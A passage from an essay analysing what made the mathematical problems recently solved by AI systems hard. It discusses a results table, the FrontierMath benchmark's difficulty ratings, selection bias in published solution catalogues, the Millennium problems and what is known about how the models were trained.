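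| Parity is not in QAC<sup>0</sup>, a limit on simple quantum circuits | Many researchers had been closing in on it | Finishing existing work |
| Largest gap between quantum and randomised queries | Exponent known to lie between 2 and 6 in 1998, and lately between 3 and 4 | Finishing existing work |
| Randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory | Never in serious doubt, and a whole group of researchers wanted to prove it | A missing method, of unknown kind |
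| Multiplying whole numbers in fewer than *n* log *n* steps | Broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s | Unclear |

The last result shows why the size of an improvement is also a bad measure of difficulty. Aaronson gives the new running time as about *n* times log *n* to the power 0.9999999999999. For numbers with a trillion binary digits, that saves less than one part in a trillion. Researchers care because nobody knew whether any saving was possible.

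Earlier, in May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the work innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. People improved on the result within weeks. The disproof looks like a different kind of result, a new combination of existing ideas that people could easily use once they had seen it.

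These frontier problems were hard for at least four reasons: their size, a connection between fields that no one had made, a construction that no one had found, and a widespread belief in the wrong answer. The categories overlap, and the Riemann proof probably belongs in more than one. The sorting is also provisional, because Aaronson commented only a day after the release and noted that people had understood almost none of the proofs. Colleagues were reportedly "closing in," but the final step may still have needed something unexpected.

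### FrontierMath and the time needed for an idea

FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, is meant to capture research-level difficulty in problems with known answers. When Epoch launched the hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

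*FrontierMath* (Glazer, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, separates three sources of difficulty. Background is the level of mathematical knowledge a problem requires, creativity is the hours an expert would need to find the key ideas, and execution is the hours needed to get from those ideas to the answer. A problem rated at ten hours for creativity and one for execution is therefore closer to Task B in the invented example at the start, and one with the ratings reversed is closer to Task A.

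These ratings are estimates, and an author who already knows the trick may misjudge how long someone else would need to see it. The ratings still provide information that solving time alone does not. Comparing them with the order in which successive models solved the problems could show whether ideas or execution limited the models.

The rise to 97.6% is strong evidence that AI faces no fixed barrier at problems that take experts a long time to understand. But the people who wrote the problems knew how to solve them, and a program had to be able to check each answer. The problems therefore didn't include questions that nobody knew how to solve, and many of the proofs released in October answered such questions.

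### Problems that stayed unsolved

OpenAI's catalogue lists problems that its model solved but doesn't count those it attempted and failed to solve, so readers can't calculate a success rate. This selection has the opposite bias to ImageNet-A, which collects one model's failures. The catalogue may contain the open problems best suited to AI.

*On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), by the computer scientist Henry Yuen, describes a summer batch of OpenAI results that included a problem Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. Neglect therefore can't explain all of the results, though AI may have started with problems that people had neglected, since Erdős alone posed thousands of questions. Even important problems that experts have tried to solve may be easier for AI than others of equal importance.

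Mowshowitz quotes a stronger reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky accepts that people could reasonably ask this about earlier results, but points out that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem most often named in advance as a warning sign. That removes much of the worry about selection for this one problem, but we still don't know how many other problems of similar difficulty AI would fail to solve.

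The Millennium Prize Problems are a small sample fixed in advance, in 2000. Six were open at the start of 2026, and by late November AI had helped to solve two of them, the Riemann hypothesis and a problem about the equations of fluid flow. That share is remarkable, but six problems are too few to give a precise success rate, and the other four may be hard in different ways.

Experts were also poor at predicting which problems would be solved. According to Williams, professional forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The psychology students who ranked insight puzzles in advance had the same trouble, since it is hard to tell how far away a solution is when the missing step is an idea.

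### What is known about the training

The laboratories have published little about how they trained these models. OpenAI attributes the October proofs to an unreleased internal model, and the August result about the zeta function came from an unreleased research version of Claude. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason, but did not describe the training problems in detail.

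Mathematics suits reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, so the companies very probably used it. The training problems may have come from a program, from textbooks and competitions, or from mathematicians paid to write new ones. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can reliably test. He may be right, but this is an inference about training that outsiders can't inspect.

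Google DeepMind has disclosed more about AlphaProof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes training the system on millions of problems that a program had translated from ordinary mathematical language. For the hardest competition problems, AlphaProof also generated a very large number of variants of each problem and trained on those. Constructed problems therefore helped with natural ones in this case. But the variants were based on human-written problems, so they could preserve features that a generator with a size parameter would miss. The competition problems also had known solutions.

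Success on open problems shows that AI systems can solve some problems that have no answer key, but not that training on artificially difficult problems gave them this ability. Their training data also included mathematics from every field, and they could make many attempts, with proof checkers to reject mistakes. In the Riemann case, an expert chose the direction. Any of these factors could have mattered more than training on longer chains or larger instances.

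A laboratory could test how much generated problems contribute by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computing power, replacing the generated problems with human-written ones for the second copy. It would then give both copies the same list of open problems, chosen in advance, and the same number of attempts.
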